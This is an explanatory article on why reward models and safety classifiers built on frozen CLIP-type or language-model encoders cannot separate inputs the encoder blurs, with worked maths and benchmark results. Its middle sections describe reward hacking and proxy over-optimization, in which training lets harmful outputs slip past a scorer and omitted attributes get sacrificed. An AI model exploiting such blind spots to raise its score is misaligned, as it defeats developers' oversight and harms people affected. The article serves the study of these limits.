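# How the limits of frozen encoders constrain reward models and safety classifiers

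## What is a frozen backbone, and how does it come to reward or flag behaviour?

A reward model is a network that scores what another AI system does, so that developers can train that system towards higher scores or pick out its best attempts. A safety classifier scores how harmful an input or output looks, and an application blocks whatever scores too high. Developers often build both by taking a large network already trained on images or text, keeping its weights fixed, and training a small component on top. The large network is the frozen backbone.

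Suppose a developer wants a robot arm to put a mug to the left of a plate. The reward should be high for a camera picture with the mug on the left and low for one with it on the right. The backbone turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the reward must be computed from that list. The lists for two such pictures can be nearly the same. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou (2026), in *Discarded or Unreachable?*, studied ten encoders of a widely used type and found that mirroring a picture hardly changes the output. Their figures work out to a cosine similarity of about 0.995 between a picture and its mirror image, where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. *ReCLIP* (2022) tested one such network directly on this kind of problem, using a sentence about two coloured shapes and two synthetic images, only one of which fitted the sentence. The network's scores mostly did not reflect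 the positions of the shapes.

The general claim is that a scorer on a frozen backbone can reward, penalize or flag only differences between inputs that the backbone's output preserves. If a harm leaves no trace in that output, the scorer cannot detect it, however good the training labels are. A similarity of 0.995 between two encodings does not prove that this has happened, since a small difference can still be reliable. Information is absent if the backbone's output no longer contains it, and unread if the output contains it but the scoring rule does not use it.

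### Encoders, embeddings and heads

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Many image encoders divide a picture into tiles. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. The network computes a vector for each tile, called a patch token, mixing in information from the other tiles layer by layer. Each patch token belongs to a known place in the grid, so together they still form a rough map of the picture.

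Most applications need one vector per picture rather than 196, so a last step, pooling, condenses the grid into a single pooled embedding. It does this either by averaging the patch tokens (with equal or learned weights) or by using an extra token that gathers information from the rest. In the smaller CLIP models, the pooled embedding has 512 numbers. Language models likewise compute a vector for every word or word fragment. A reward model for text typically uses the last of these vectors, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes, though some designs average over the whole response.

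The head is the small function that turns an embedding into a score or a label. The simplest is a linear head, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. A readout is the whole rule for getting an answer from a backbone. It specifies which layer and tokens to use, and which head or similarity score to apply.

### How CLIP learns its embeddings

CLIP is the standard example of an encoder reused in this way. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They first trained a model to predict each caption word by word, but it learned too slowly, so they switched to the easier task of matching each caption in a batch to its picture.

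A training step starts with a batch of N image-caption pairs, where N was 32,768. An image encoder turns the pictures into N vectors and a text encoder does the same for the captions. A linear projection brings both sets to the same number of dimensions, and the program scales every vector to length 1. It then computes the cosine similarity between every picture and every caption. For two vectors u and v this is

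cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The result is a table of N × N similarities, over a billion entries in this case. Only the N entries on the diagonal belong to real pairs. Writing s(i, j) for the similarity of picture i and caption j, the loss for picture i is

−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ],

where τ, the temperature, is a learned number that sets how sharply the loss separates close competitors. The program computes the same loss for each caption across all the pictures and averages the two. Adjusting the weights of both encoders to lower this loss pulls matching pictures and captions together and pushes the other combinations apart.

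This objective pushes the encoders to represent a distinction only when it helps to find the right caption. If a caption mentions a mug, a plate and a kitchen table, those objects are usually enough to identify it among 32,768. The mug's position would matter if the batch also held a nearly identical caption with the positions swapped, but random batches rarely do. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) points out that in contrastive training generally, the choice of matching pairs controls which inputs the representation treats as equivalent. In CLIP, the captions determine those pairs, and captions seldom mention position. In *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) searched LAION-2B, a public corpus used to train open versions of CLIP, and found common spatial prepositions in about 0.2% of its captions. Rarity is probably only part of the explanation,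 because up-weighting the captions that contain prepositions did not solve the problem in their tests.

### Three common readouts

The simplest readout needs no training. The developer writes a sentence, encodes it with the text encoder, and uses the cosine similarity between that vector and the embedding of the current picture as the score. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used this score to train a simulated humanoid robot, with prompts as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The robot learned to kneel, sit in a lotus position and do the splits. It never learned to stand with its arms crossed, and the researchers conjecture that their CLIP model could not distinguish that pose from ordinary standing. The same readout can classify pictures into any categories the developer can name, by encoding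 a sentence for each category and choosing the one most similar to the picture.

A linear head replaces the sentence with weights fitted to examples. In the notation of Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, the reward for a response y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = g(φ(x, y)),

where φ is the encoder and g a thin head. They call this a popular architecture for reward models of text. For a linear head, g(h) = w · h + b, with one weight in w for each number in the embedding h. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained such a head on Qwen3-VL, an open model that takes both images and text. They averaged the model's internal vectors over the words of the response, at a layer somewhat below the top, and left out the constant b. On the version with two billion parameters the head has 2,048 weights.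 Some heads are a little larger. *OR Else* (2026) puts a small neural network of about a million parameters on a frozen Llama-3.2-1B.

Scoring an image against a prompt is also a linear operation on the (normalized) image embedding. The weights must be a vector that the text encoder produces for some string of words, whereas a trained head can use any weights. This restriction can decide whether a scorer works. In Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's left/right tests, ordinary captions scored at chance, while trained linear heads recovered the side 65 to 94% of the time from the same image embeddings.

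The third readout hands the patch tokens to a language model. The tokens enter the model alongside the words of a question, and it generates a verdict, e.g., which of two descriptions fits the picture better. This route bypasses the pooled embedding, so detail that pooling would have lost can still reach the verdict. It costs more, because the model has to generate text for every judgment. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on MMRB2, a benchmark of preferences over text and images. Qwen3-VL as a generating judge scored 64.6, against 59.9 for their linear head on the same backbone. (Their head is something of a hybrid, since it sits on the internal vectors of a language model that has already processed the image. A linear head on CLIP's pooled embedding has much less to work with.)

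### How a score becomes a training signal

People find it hard to say that an answer deserves 7.3 out of 10, and easier to say which of two answers is better. Most reward models therefore learn from preference pairs: a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that the first response wins,

P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

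and the loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. If both responses score the same, the model gives each an even chance and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. A lead of 2 for the preferred response brings the loss down to about 0.13. A lead of 2 for the wrong one raises it to about 2.13. Pairs that the head already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect on its weights, and training concentrates on the close and the misranked ones.

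The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, and a reward of 5 has no meaning on its own. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. For a linear head, the difference is w · (h⁺ − h⁻), so a pair affects training only through the difference between its two embeddings. If the embeddings are identical, the pair's loss is log 2 for every w.

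The pairs need not come from human judges. Li and colleagues took captions from the web and changed one fact in each, such as turning a red fence blue. They used the original as the preferred response and the altered copy as the rejected one. This is an easy way to get thousands of pairs, but the choice of pairs matters a lot because their head learned to score whatever separates a caption from its damaged copy, which is related to quality but not the same.

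Once the head has its weights, developers can use the score in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the system under training (the policy) acts, receives a score, and shifts towards actions that bring higher scores. In the humanoid experiments of Rocamonde and colleagues, the simulator rendered a picture of each state, CLIP encoded the pictures in batches, and the cosine similarity to the prompt replaced a hand-written reward. When the policy is a language model, the action is a piece of text, and the procedure is otherwise much the same. The algorithm has no independent check on the score. The head in *OR Else* ranked only 60 to 61% of pairs correctly on its own training data, and it then supplied the reward for every policy-optimization run in the paper.

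In best-of-N selection, the policy produces N candidate answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Li and colleagues used N = 16. The policy's weights do not change, so selection can only choose among answers the policy already produces. This limits both the benefit of selection and the damage from a faulty score.

A safety classifier usually learns from examples labelled harmful or harmless, rather than from pairs. It blocks any input or output that scores above a threshold t. Raising t lets more harmful material through, and lowering it blocks more harmless material. If a harmful input and a harmless one have the same score, the classifier will block both or neither, whatever the value of t.

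### Why developers freeze the backbone

Developers freeze a backbone mostly to save computation. Li and colleagues estimate that training their head took about a thousandth of the computation that fine-tuning the whole backbone would have required. A head with few weights can also be trained on little data. *OR Else* used 8,000 preference pairs. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted five linear heads, for qualities such as accuracy and clarity, on 9,400 pairs. The backbone's output for a given input never changes, so they could compute the embeddings once and fit the heads to the stored values.

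In this last case, Wang and colleagues froze the backbone only after adapting it to human preferences on 95,017 pairs, using a method that trains a small set of added weights. That adaptation could in principle introduce a distinction missing from the original backbone. Once the backbone is frozen, the heads are limited in the same way as any others.

Speed also matters, because a reward model may have to score millions of responses in one training run. A head needs only a single pass of the input through the backbone. Wang and colleagues get all five of their scores from that pass, and measured their system at 17.5 to 20.7 times the speed of a judge that generates its assessment as text, depending on model size.

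With a fixed backbone and a linear head, each pair's loss is a convex function of the head's weights, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. Adding a quadratic penalty to keep the weights small leaves exactly one best solution, which gradient descent reaches from any starting point. Practical optimizers depart somewhat from this ideal, but a developer using a linear head still has much less reason to worry about an unlucky training run. Heads with a hidden layer, like the one in *OR Else*, lose the guarantee.

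Developers still commonly fine-tune the whole model when they have the resources. *CRISP* (2026), which models cultural propriety, trains the backbone and the head of its reward models together. When Li and colleagues unfroze their backbone and trained on 15,000 curated preference pairs, accuracy on one benchmark rose by 11 points, to 61.3%. On their own altered captions, however, the model with the frozen backbone did as well as the fully trained one, so how much freezing hurts accuracy seems to depend a good deal on the data.

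In the same experiments, the remaining settings made little difference once the backbone was fixed. Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of learning rate, temperature and weight penalty. All of them ranked at least 99.5% of pairs correctly on data like the training data, and picking the best one for other data changed the benchmark result by 0.03 percentage points. More pairs, longer training and different loss functions changed the result by at most 1.4 points, while moving the head from the backbone's last layer to a better one raised it by 5.8 points.

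## Why can no reward separate two things the encoder maps to the same point?

Let x stand for whatever the reward model scores, such as a camera picture or a prompt together with a response. The score is r(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the frozen encoder and g the head. If two inputs a and b have the same embedding, the head receives the same numbers for both, so

r(a) = g(φ(a)) = g(φ(b)) = r(b).

All the inputs that share one embedding form a level set of the encoder φ. The reward is the same for every input in a level set, whether the head is linear, a deep network or the average of a hundred networks.

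Training labels can only change the score of a level set as a whole. Suppose nine in ten inputs in a level set are harmless and labellers give them a value of 1, while the tenth is harmful and gets −5. A head that minimizes squared error gives all of them the average, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. The harmful input then scores 5.4 too high, and each harmless one scores 0.6 too low because it shares a level set with the harmful one.

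Whether two inputs map to the same point can depend on which of the encoder's outputs the reward uses. Two pictures with the same pooled embedding may still have different patch tokens, and a reward that uses the patch tokens may separate them. But if a program shrinks photographs to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding them, and two photographs differ only in small print that the shrinking erases, the encoder receives the same pixels for both, and no reward computed from any of its outputs can separate them.

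### Two sources of error in a reward model

Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses to one prompt, each with two binary features: y₁ = (1, 0), y₂ = (0, 1) and y₃ = (1, 1). Annotators as a group prefer y₁ to y₂ two times in three, y₂ to y₃ two times in three, and y₃ to y₁ two times in three. An encoder that keeps only the first feature maps y₁ and y₃ to the same point, so they receive the same reward. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that y₁ beats y₃ half the time, but the true rate is one third.

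An encoder that keeps both features gives each response its own point, but the reward still cannot fit the data. In the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins two times in three must have a reward log 2, or about 0.69, higher than its rival's. So y₁ would have to score 0.69 above y₂, y₂ 0.69 above y₃, and y₃ 0.69 above y₁. These leads add up to 3 log 2, about 2.08, but the differences between any three numbers, taken in a circle, add up to zero. Circular preferences like these are called a Condorcet cycle. Pooling the judgments of several annotators can produce one even if each annotator is consistent.

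Dong and colleagues turn the two failures into an exact formula. For a pair of responses, let p̄ be the pooled probability that annotators prefer the first, and let p̃ be the average of p̄ over all pairs with the same two embeddings. Let L* be the loss of an ideal model that knows every p̄. The excess loss of a reward r is then

L(r) − L* = E[KL(p̄ ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr))],

where Δr is the difference between the two rewards, σ(Δr) is the win probability it implies, and E is the average over pairs. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. The first term is the embedding loss, which comes from merging pairs that annotators treat differently. The second is the agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce. The split leaves no remainder because σ(Δr) is the same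 for all pairs with the same two embeddings, so only the average of p̄ over those pairs affects the fit.

For the three responses, both encoders give the same excess loss, about 0.057 per pair of different responses, but it falls in different terms. With the one-feature encoder, p̃ is ½ for every pair. A constant reward fits that perfectly, so all the excess loss is embedding loss. With the two-feature encoder, the embedding loss is zero, but the best reward is still a constant, so all the excess loss is agreement cost.

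More generally, suppose a richer encoder keeps every distinction that a poorer one makes and adds some. Dong and colleagues prove that moving to the richer encoder cannot increase the mean squared gap between p̄ and p̃, and cannot decrease a lower bound on the agreement cost. A rising lower bound does not prove that the cost itself rises. But in their experiments on synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot dialogues, agreement cost did rise and embedding loss fell as they added embedding dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

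How much this matters for safety depends on the harm. If annotators broadly agree that one output is harmful and another is not, there is no cycle to expose, and an encoder that separates the two should help. The second term is more likely to matter for contested judgments, such as what counts as offensive. Training the encoder and the head together does not guarantee the best balance. In ten rounds on synthetic data, Dong and colleagues alternated between refitting a reward and shifting the responses towards higher scores, and the total excess loss went up.

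### How training treats outputs with equal scores

When developers train a policy on a reward, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy π₀, partly to keep its outputs coherent. For a fixed prompt with possible outputs y, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π₀(y)].

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence of the new policy from the starting one, and β sets the weight of the penalty. To find the best policy, one adds a multiplier μ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out, this gives

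r(y) − β (log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1) + μ = 0,

and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which researchers on language models later largely rediscovered.

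Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β].

If a and b lie in one level set, their rewards are equal, so the exponential is 1 and the two outputs keep their starting ratio whatever the value of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about diversity. If all correct answers to a maths problem earn the same reward, training does not make the rare ones more common relative to the usual ones. The same formula applies to a harmful and a harmless output with equal scores. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting policy as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Outputs in one level set receive identical evidence, so their relative odds do not change.

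Their absolute probabilities can change a lot. Suppose that 10% of a policy's outputs fall in one level set, 9% harmless and 1% harmful. All other outputs are harmless and share a reward that is lower by 2β. A set with a starting share p and a reward advantage Δ ends up with a share of

p e^(Δ/β) / (p e^(Δ/β) + 1 − p),

which is the formula that *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026) derives for rewards of 1 or 0, with Δ in place of 1. Here e² is about 7.39, so the new share is 0.739 / (0.739 + 0.9), or about 45%. One tenth of the set is still harmful, so harmful outputs rise from 1% to about 4.5% of the total. The reward never ranked harmful outputs above the harmless ones in their set. They became more common because they share an embedding with something the developer wanted.

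| Reward advantage of the level set | Its share of all outputs | Harmful share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% |
| β | 23% | 2.3% |
| 2β | 45% | 4.5% |
| 4β | 86% | 8.6% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 10% |

In the last row, the policy has become the starting policy restricted to the level set, and the harmful share can rise no further.

Best-of-N selection has the same property if it breaks ties at random. The conclusion holds for any procedure that changes an output's probability based only on its score.

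The formula describes the optimum, and actual training can depart from it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an idealized policy that follows the gradient of expected reward. For outcomes i and j with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, the logarithm of pᵢ/pⱼ changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ, where a is an outcome's reward minus the current average. If the rewards are equal and above average, the more common outcome becomes even more likely relative to the other. In the example, if the harmless 9% and the harmful 1% are each treated as a single outcome, training would favour the harmless one, but it would have favoured the harmful one if that had been more common. Sinha and colleagues also used GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a policy on a grid with four equally rewarded regions, and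 the policy put most of its probability on one region.

### Near-collisions

The argument holds strictly only for exact collisions. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's mirror-image pictures are near-collisions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.995, so the argument applies to them only approximately.

For two vectors u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

Two unit-length embeddings u and v with a cosine of 0.99 are √0.02, or about 0.14, apart. A linear head's reward gap is w · (u − v), which is at most about 0.14‖w‖. (For a head with hidden layers, the same bound holds with the head's steepest slope in place of ‖w‖.) To give the preferred response a lead of 2, w must have a length of at least about 14. If the embeddings pointed in opposite directions, a length of 1 would be enough. The usual penalty on weights grows with the square of their length, so it is 200 times as large for the nearly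 identical pair.

A long weight vector also magnifies every other difference along the same direction. How much this reduces accuracy depends on how the embeddings vary for unrelated reasons. If they vary equally in all 512 dimensions, the standard deviation in any one direction is about 0.044. A shift of 0.14 is then more than three standard deviations, and a threshold halfway between the two groups would classify about 95% of cases correctly. If the standard deviation along that direction were 0.14, accuracy would fall to about 69%. Both figures assume that the property always shifts the embedding in the same direction. If the direction changes with the rest of the image, a single linear head may detect the property much less accurately.

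The head must also learn the right direction from examples. A simple method is to subtract the average embedding of n harmless examples from the average embedding of n harmful ones. For vectors of length 1 with the even spread above, the squared error of this estimate is about 2/n, while the squared distance to be detected is 0.02. The two are equal with 100 examples of each kind, and reducing the squared error to a tenth of the squared distance takes about 1,000 of each. Minimal pairs, which differ only in the property under test, can greatly reduce the number of examples needed because most of the unrelated variation cancels within each pair.

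Optimization can greatly magnify a small reward gap. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, two outputs start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, optimization makes the higher-reward output 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. So a near-collision behaves like a collision only if the reward gap is small compared with β. With a weak penalty, a tiny gap in favor of the harmless output may nearly eliminate the harmful one.

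A tiny reward gap in the wrong direction has just as large an effect. If β is 0.02 and noise in the training data makes the harmful output's reward 0.1 higher than the harmless one's, optimization multiplies the odds of the harmful output against the harmless one by e⁵, about 148. Odds of 1 to 9 become about 16 to 1. An exact collision would have left the odds at 1 to 9, so under strong optimization a near-collision with a badly estimated direction can do more damage than an exact one.

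### Why an omitted attribute can get worse

In the calculation with the 10% level set, the make-up of that set kept harm from ever exceeding 10% of outputs. Harm can rise further if it is concentrated where the scores are high. For example, a high-scoring level set might hold only 2% of the starting outputs, half of them harmful, and have an advantage of 4β. The policy again starts with 1% harmful outputs, but after training the set's share is about 53% and the harmful share is about 26%.

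This can be expected in some tasks because avoiding harm uses up resources that could have raised the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who gives a robot an incomplete objective. The world has L attributes that the human cares about, each with some minimum value, and the human's utility is continuous and increases with every attribute. A constraint limits which states are possible. Raising any attribute uses up slack in the constraint, and once no slack is left, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The robot's own objective, the proxy, increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The robot raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

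Their first theorem is that if the state of the world settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute were above its minimum in the final state. The robot could lower it slightly, which would loosen the constraint and let the robot raise an attribute that the proxy counts. This would increase the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

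A property that the encoder does not preserve is an omitted attribute in this sense. For example, a robot arm's reward might be computed from image embeddings that encode how much of the table it has cleared but not whether it has scratched the surface. If moving carefully takes longer, a robot that optimizes this reward hard enough will move less carefully to work faster, even though scratches do not increase the reward.

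Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the effect with a content recommender. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Their squares may add up to at most 100. If the recommender optimizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the highest possible true utility is 20, with all four attributes at 5. Maximizing the proxy instead puts revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, which lowers true utility to about 14.1.

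As this example shows, an attribute can fall to its minimum without causing a disaster. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy makes the human arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to states that are either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The first condition holds, for instance, when utility and the constraint are both sums of one term per attribute, each extra unit of an attribute always uses up at least some fixed amount of the constraint, and the utility gained from that unit shrinks towards zero relative to the amount it uses up.

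For reward models, the theorem's argument assumes that avoiding scratches slows the robot down. If the robot can avoid them without slowing down, it gains nothing by scratching the table, and the argument gives no reason to expect more scratches. It also assumes that optimization runs to completion, but a KL penalty or a limited training run stops it earlier.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a version in which the reward only partly drives optimization. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers K of them. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour, rather than objectives the agent has already absorbed. If the developer's weight on a dimension is w and the evaluation's weight is r, the agent acts as if the weight were λr + (1 − λ)w on covered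 dimensions and (1 − λ)w on the others. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into an uncovered dimension, and that it puts in less than the ideal if every dimension receives some effort.

Suppose two dimensions matter equally, only one is covered, with the correct weight, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The ideal split of effort is 50 to 50, but the actual split is 80 to 20 in favor of the covered dimension when λ = 0.5, and 99 to 1 when λ = 0.9.

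Wang and Huang's argument that a single overall score loses the most information, because it is only one number, seems mistaken as a general claim. In their own model, a single score equal to the developer's true objective would produce the ideal allocation, and the damage comes from leaving dimensions out of the score.

### What can still reduce an unscored harm

A harm often occurs with features that the encoder does represent, and a reward can act on those. Suppose 1% of outputs are harmful and 80% of these contain a recognizable feature. Another 1% of outputs are harmless but also contain the feature. If the reward for outputs with the feature is lower by 4β and all other outputs score the same, training cuts the harmful share from 1% to about 0.22%, even though the head has learned nothing about the harm itself. The method then becomes less effective, because about 93% of the remaining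 harmful outputs lack the feature. Similarly, in Wang and Huang's model, uncovered dimensions can benefit from effort spent on correlated ones, but a shortfall remains if the correlation is imperfect.

The policy network can also change the outcome. The formula for π* treats each output's probability as separately adjustable, but in a real network an update that makes one output less likely changes the probabilities of many others. The policy may represent a distinction that the reward's encoder has lost, so a penalty on openly harmful outputs could spread to harmful outputs that score well. A reward for a harmless output could also spread to its harmful neighbours, and the reward does not determine which of these happens.

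*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that such departures from theory can be large even in very simple networks. The experiments trained policies that choose each token based only on the previous one, and rewarded valid outputs. Across eight random starting models, nearly all outputs became valid, but their variety collapsed. The trained policies ended up further from the target distribution than other policies the same design could represent.

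Developers can add reward terms from other sources to separate outputs that the encoder maps to the same point. Two outputs keep their starting ratio only if their total rewards are equal. A force sensor on the robot arm, for example, could separate a gentle grip from a damaging one that looks the same on camera. The extra term needs enough weight, because if harmful outputs gain 2β from the picture reward and lose only β from the sensor, they still become more common relative to outputs that neither term affects. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem with fixed weighted sums, which can hide what is happening on individual dimensions and steer training towards the easier ones, even if each term is a sound measure.

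Finally, the starting policy limits how much more common harmful outputs can become. In the formula for π*, an output with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. An output in a level set that starts with 10% of the total probability can become at most ten times as likely. If harmful outputs in that set made up one in a million of all outputs before training, they would make up at most one in a hundred thousand afterward.

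Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a robot holds every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level, and the proxy is suitably built, each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. A KL penalty is a looser safeguard because it limits the overall change in the policy without singling out the harmful part. Developers also weaken it when they lower its coefficient, β, to get more reward.

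## Which distinctions do CLIP-type encoders blur?

Finding where near-collisions occur requires images that differ visibly but have similar embeddings. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced a way to collect them automatically. They encoded images from two large public collections with both OpenAI's CLIP and DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs. The DINOv2 threshold excludes near-duplicates.

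The MMVP benchmark has 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Language models that accept images got credit for a pair only if they were right about both images, so guessing would score 25%. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini did better than that.

Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the questions into nine visual patterns. For a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, they collected 15 pairs per pattern and tested ten CLIP-type encoders directly. Each encoder had to match the two images in a pair to two short descriptions by similarity. The table shows results for three of the encoders, as the number of pairs matched correctly out of 15 for each pattern. Guessing independently for each image would get about four pairs right.

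| Visual pattern | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L | SigLIP | DFN ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Presence of specific features | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| State and condition | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Quantity and count | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Position and relations | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Color and appearance | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Text | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 2 | 8 | 8 |

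Tong and colleagues concluded that larger networks and more training data helped with only two patterns, "color and appearance" and "state and condition". The largest encoder, with about 12 times as many parameters as OpenAI's, still matched only a third of all pairs. But each pattern had only 15 pairs, and some models also improved a lot on viewpoint. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to OpenAI's CLIP, because most of the pairs come from a search for images that it confuses.

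A trained head may still be able to separate a CLIP-blind pair, because the two embeddings are not identical. Two unit-length embeddings with a cosine of 0.95 are about 0.32 apart, roughly three times as far as the mirror images with a cosine of 0.995. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (Herzog and Wang, 2026) gives another reason not to treat high similarity as blindness. When image-to-image similarity was used to find pictures of the same animal in a collection of cats and dogs, CLIP scored 87.1, DINOv2 81.8 and the newer DINOv3 84.3, while CLIP with a text prompt scored 99.3. The paper's explanation is that pictures of a cat and a dog may rightly be similar, since they can share a background, a pose or a style.

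### Word order and binding

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) had already tested CLIP with altered captions. It introduced ARO, a benchmark of more than 50,000 cases on attributes, relations and word order. In the attribute and relation cases, the model has to choose between the true caption and one with two words or phrases swapped, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse".

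CLIP scored the true caption above an altered one 62% of the time when attributes were swapped, 61% for verbs and 56% for spatial relations. Guessing would give 50%. BLIP, another vision-language model, got 88% on attributes. In the word-order test, CLIP ranked the original caption first among five versions 46% of the time on one set of photographs and 59% on another, against 20% for guessing, so word order affects its scores, but only weakly. The attribute errors are failures of binding, meaning that the encoder represents which colors and objects are present better than which color belongs to which object.

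High ARO scores are hard to interpret because the false captions are often absurd. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (2023), a captioning model with its image input replaced by zeros still scored 83.7% on attributes, 86.2% on relations and over 98% on word order. Restoring the image raised the relation score to only 86.6%. CLIP's low scores still show that its similarity score is not very sensitive even to absurd word orders.

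*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by making each caption true of only one image. Each example has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as a tree in a shopping cart and a shopping cart in a tree. Four expert annotators made 400 examples. A model passes the text test if it prefers the right caption for each image, and the image test if it prefers the right image for each caption. Random scores would pass each test 25% of the time. To pass both, the two correct pairings must outscore the two wrong ones, which happens by chance one time in six. CLIP and the other models mostly scored near or below chance, while people did well. But some of the examples are difficult for reasons other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of them required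 complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text.

A little algebra shows what such a failure can mean. Write t₀ and t₁ for the caption embeddings and i₀ and i₁ for the image embeddings. If the correct pairings both outscore the wrong ones, then

t₀·i₀ + t₁·i₁ − t₀·i₁ − t₁·i₀ = (t₀ − t₁)·(i₀ − i₁) > 0.

To match two captions to two images by similarity, a model needs the difference between the caption embeddings to point in roughly the same direction as the difference between the image embeddings. It can fail because the text encoder gives both captions nearly the same vector, because the image encoder gives both images nearly the same vector, or because both differences are large but unrelated. Only the second problem would limit a head trained on image embeddings. Most of the tests in this section score only similarity, so they don't show which problem caused a failure.

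### Position and number

CLIP-type encoders get some of their lowest scores on spatial relations. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested several encoders on Kamath and colleagues' What'sUp benchmark, where the candidate captions for each photograph differ only in the preposition. With four captions per photograph, chance is 25%; two versions of CLIP got 31.9% and 30.5%, and SigLIP got 26.0%. On two-option spatial questions about everyday photographs, where chance is 50%, all three scored between 47% and 52%. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's left/right tests gave a similar result with ordinary captions, but not with trained heads.

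There is less evidence on counting. The ten encoders that Tong and colleagues tested each matched between one and six of 15 counting pairs correctly. These results are enough to show that counting is unreliable under the similarity readout, but not to rank the models or determine at what count the errors begin.

### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tests negation with NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples. In one task, the model chooses among four captions, some of which state that an object is absent. On one set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the correct caption only mentioned objects in the picture, but 3% of the time when that caption only stated what was missing.

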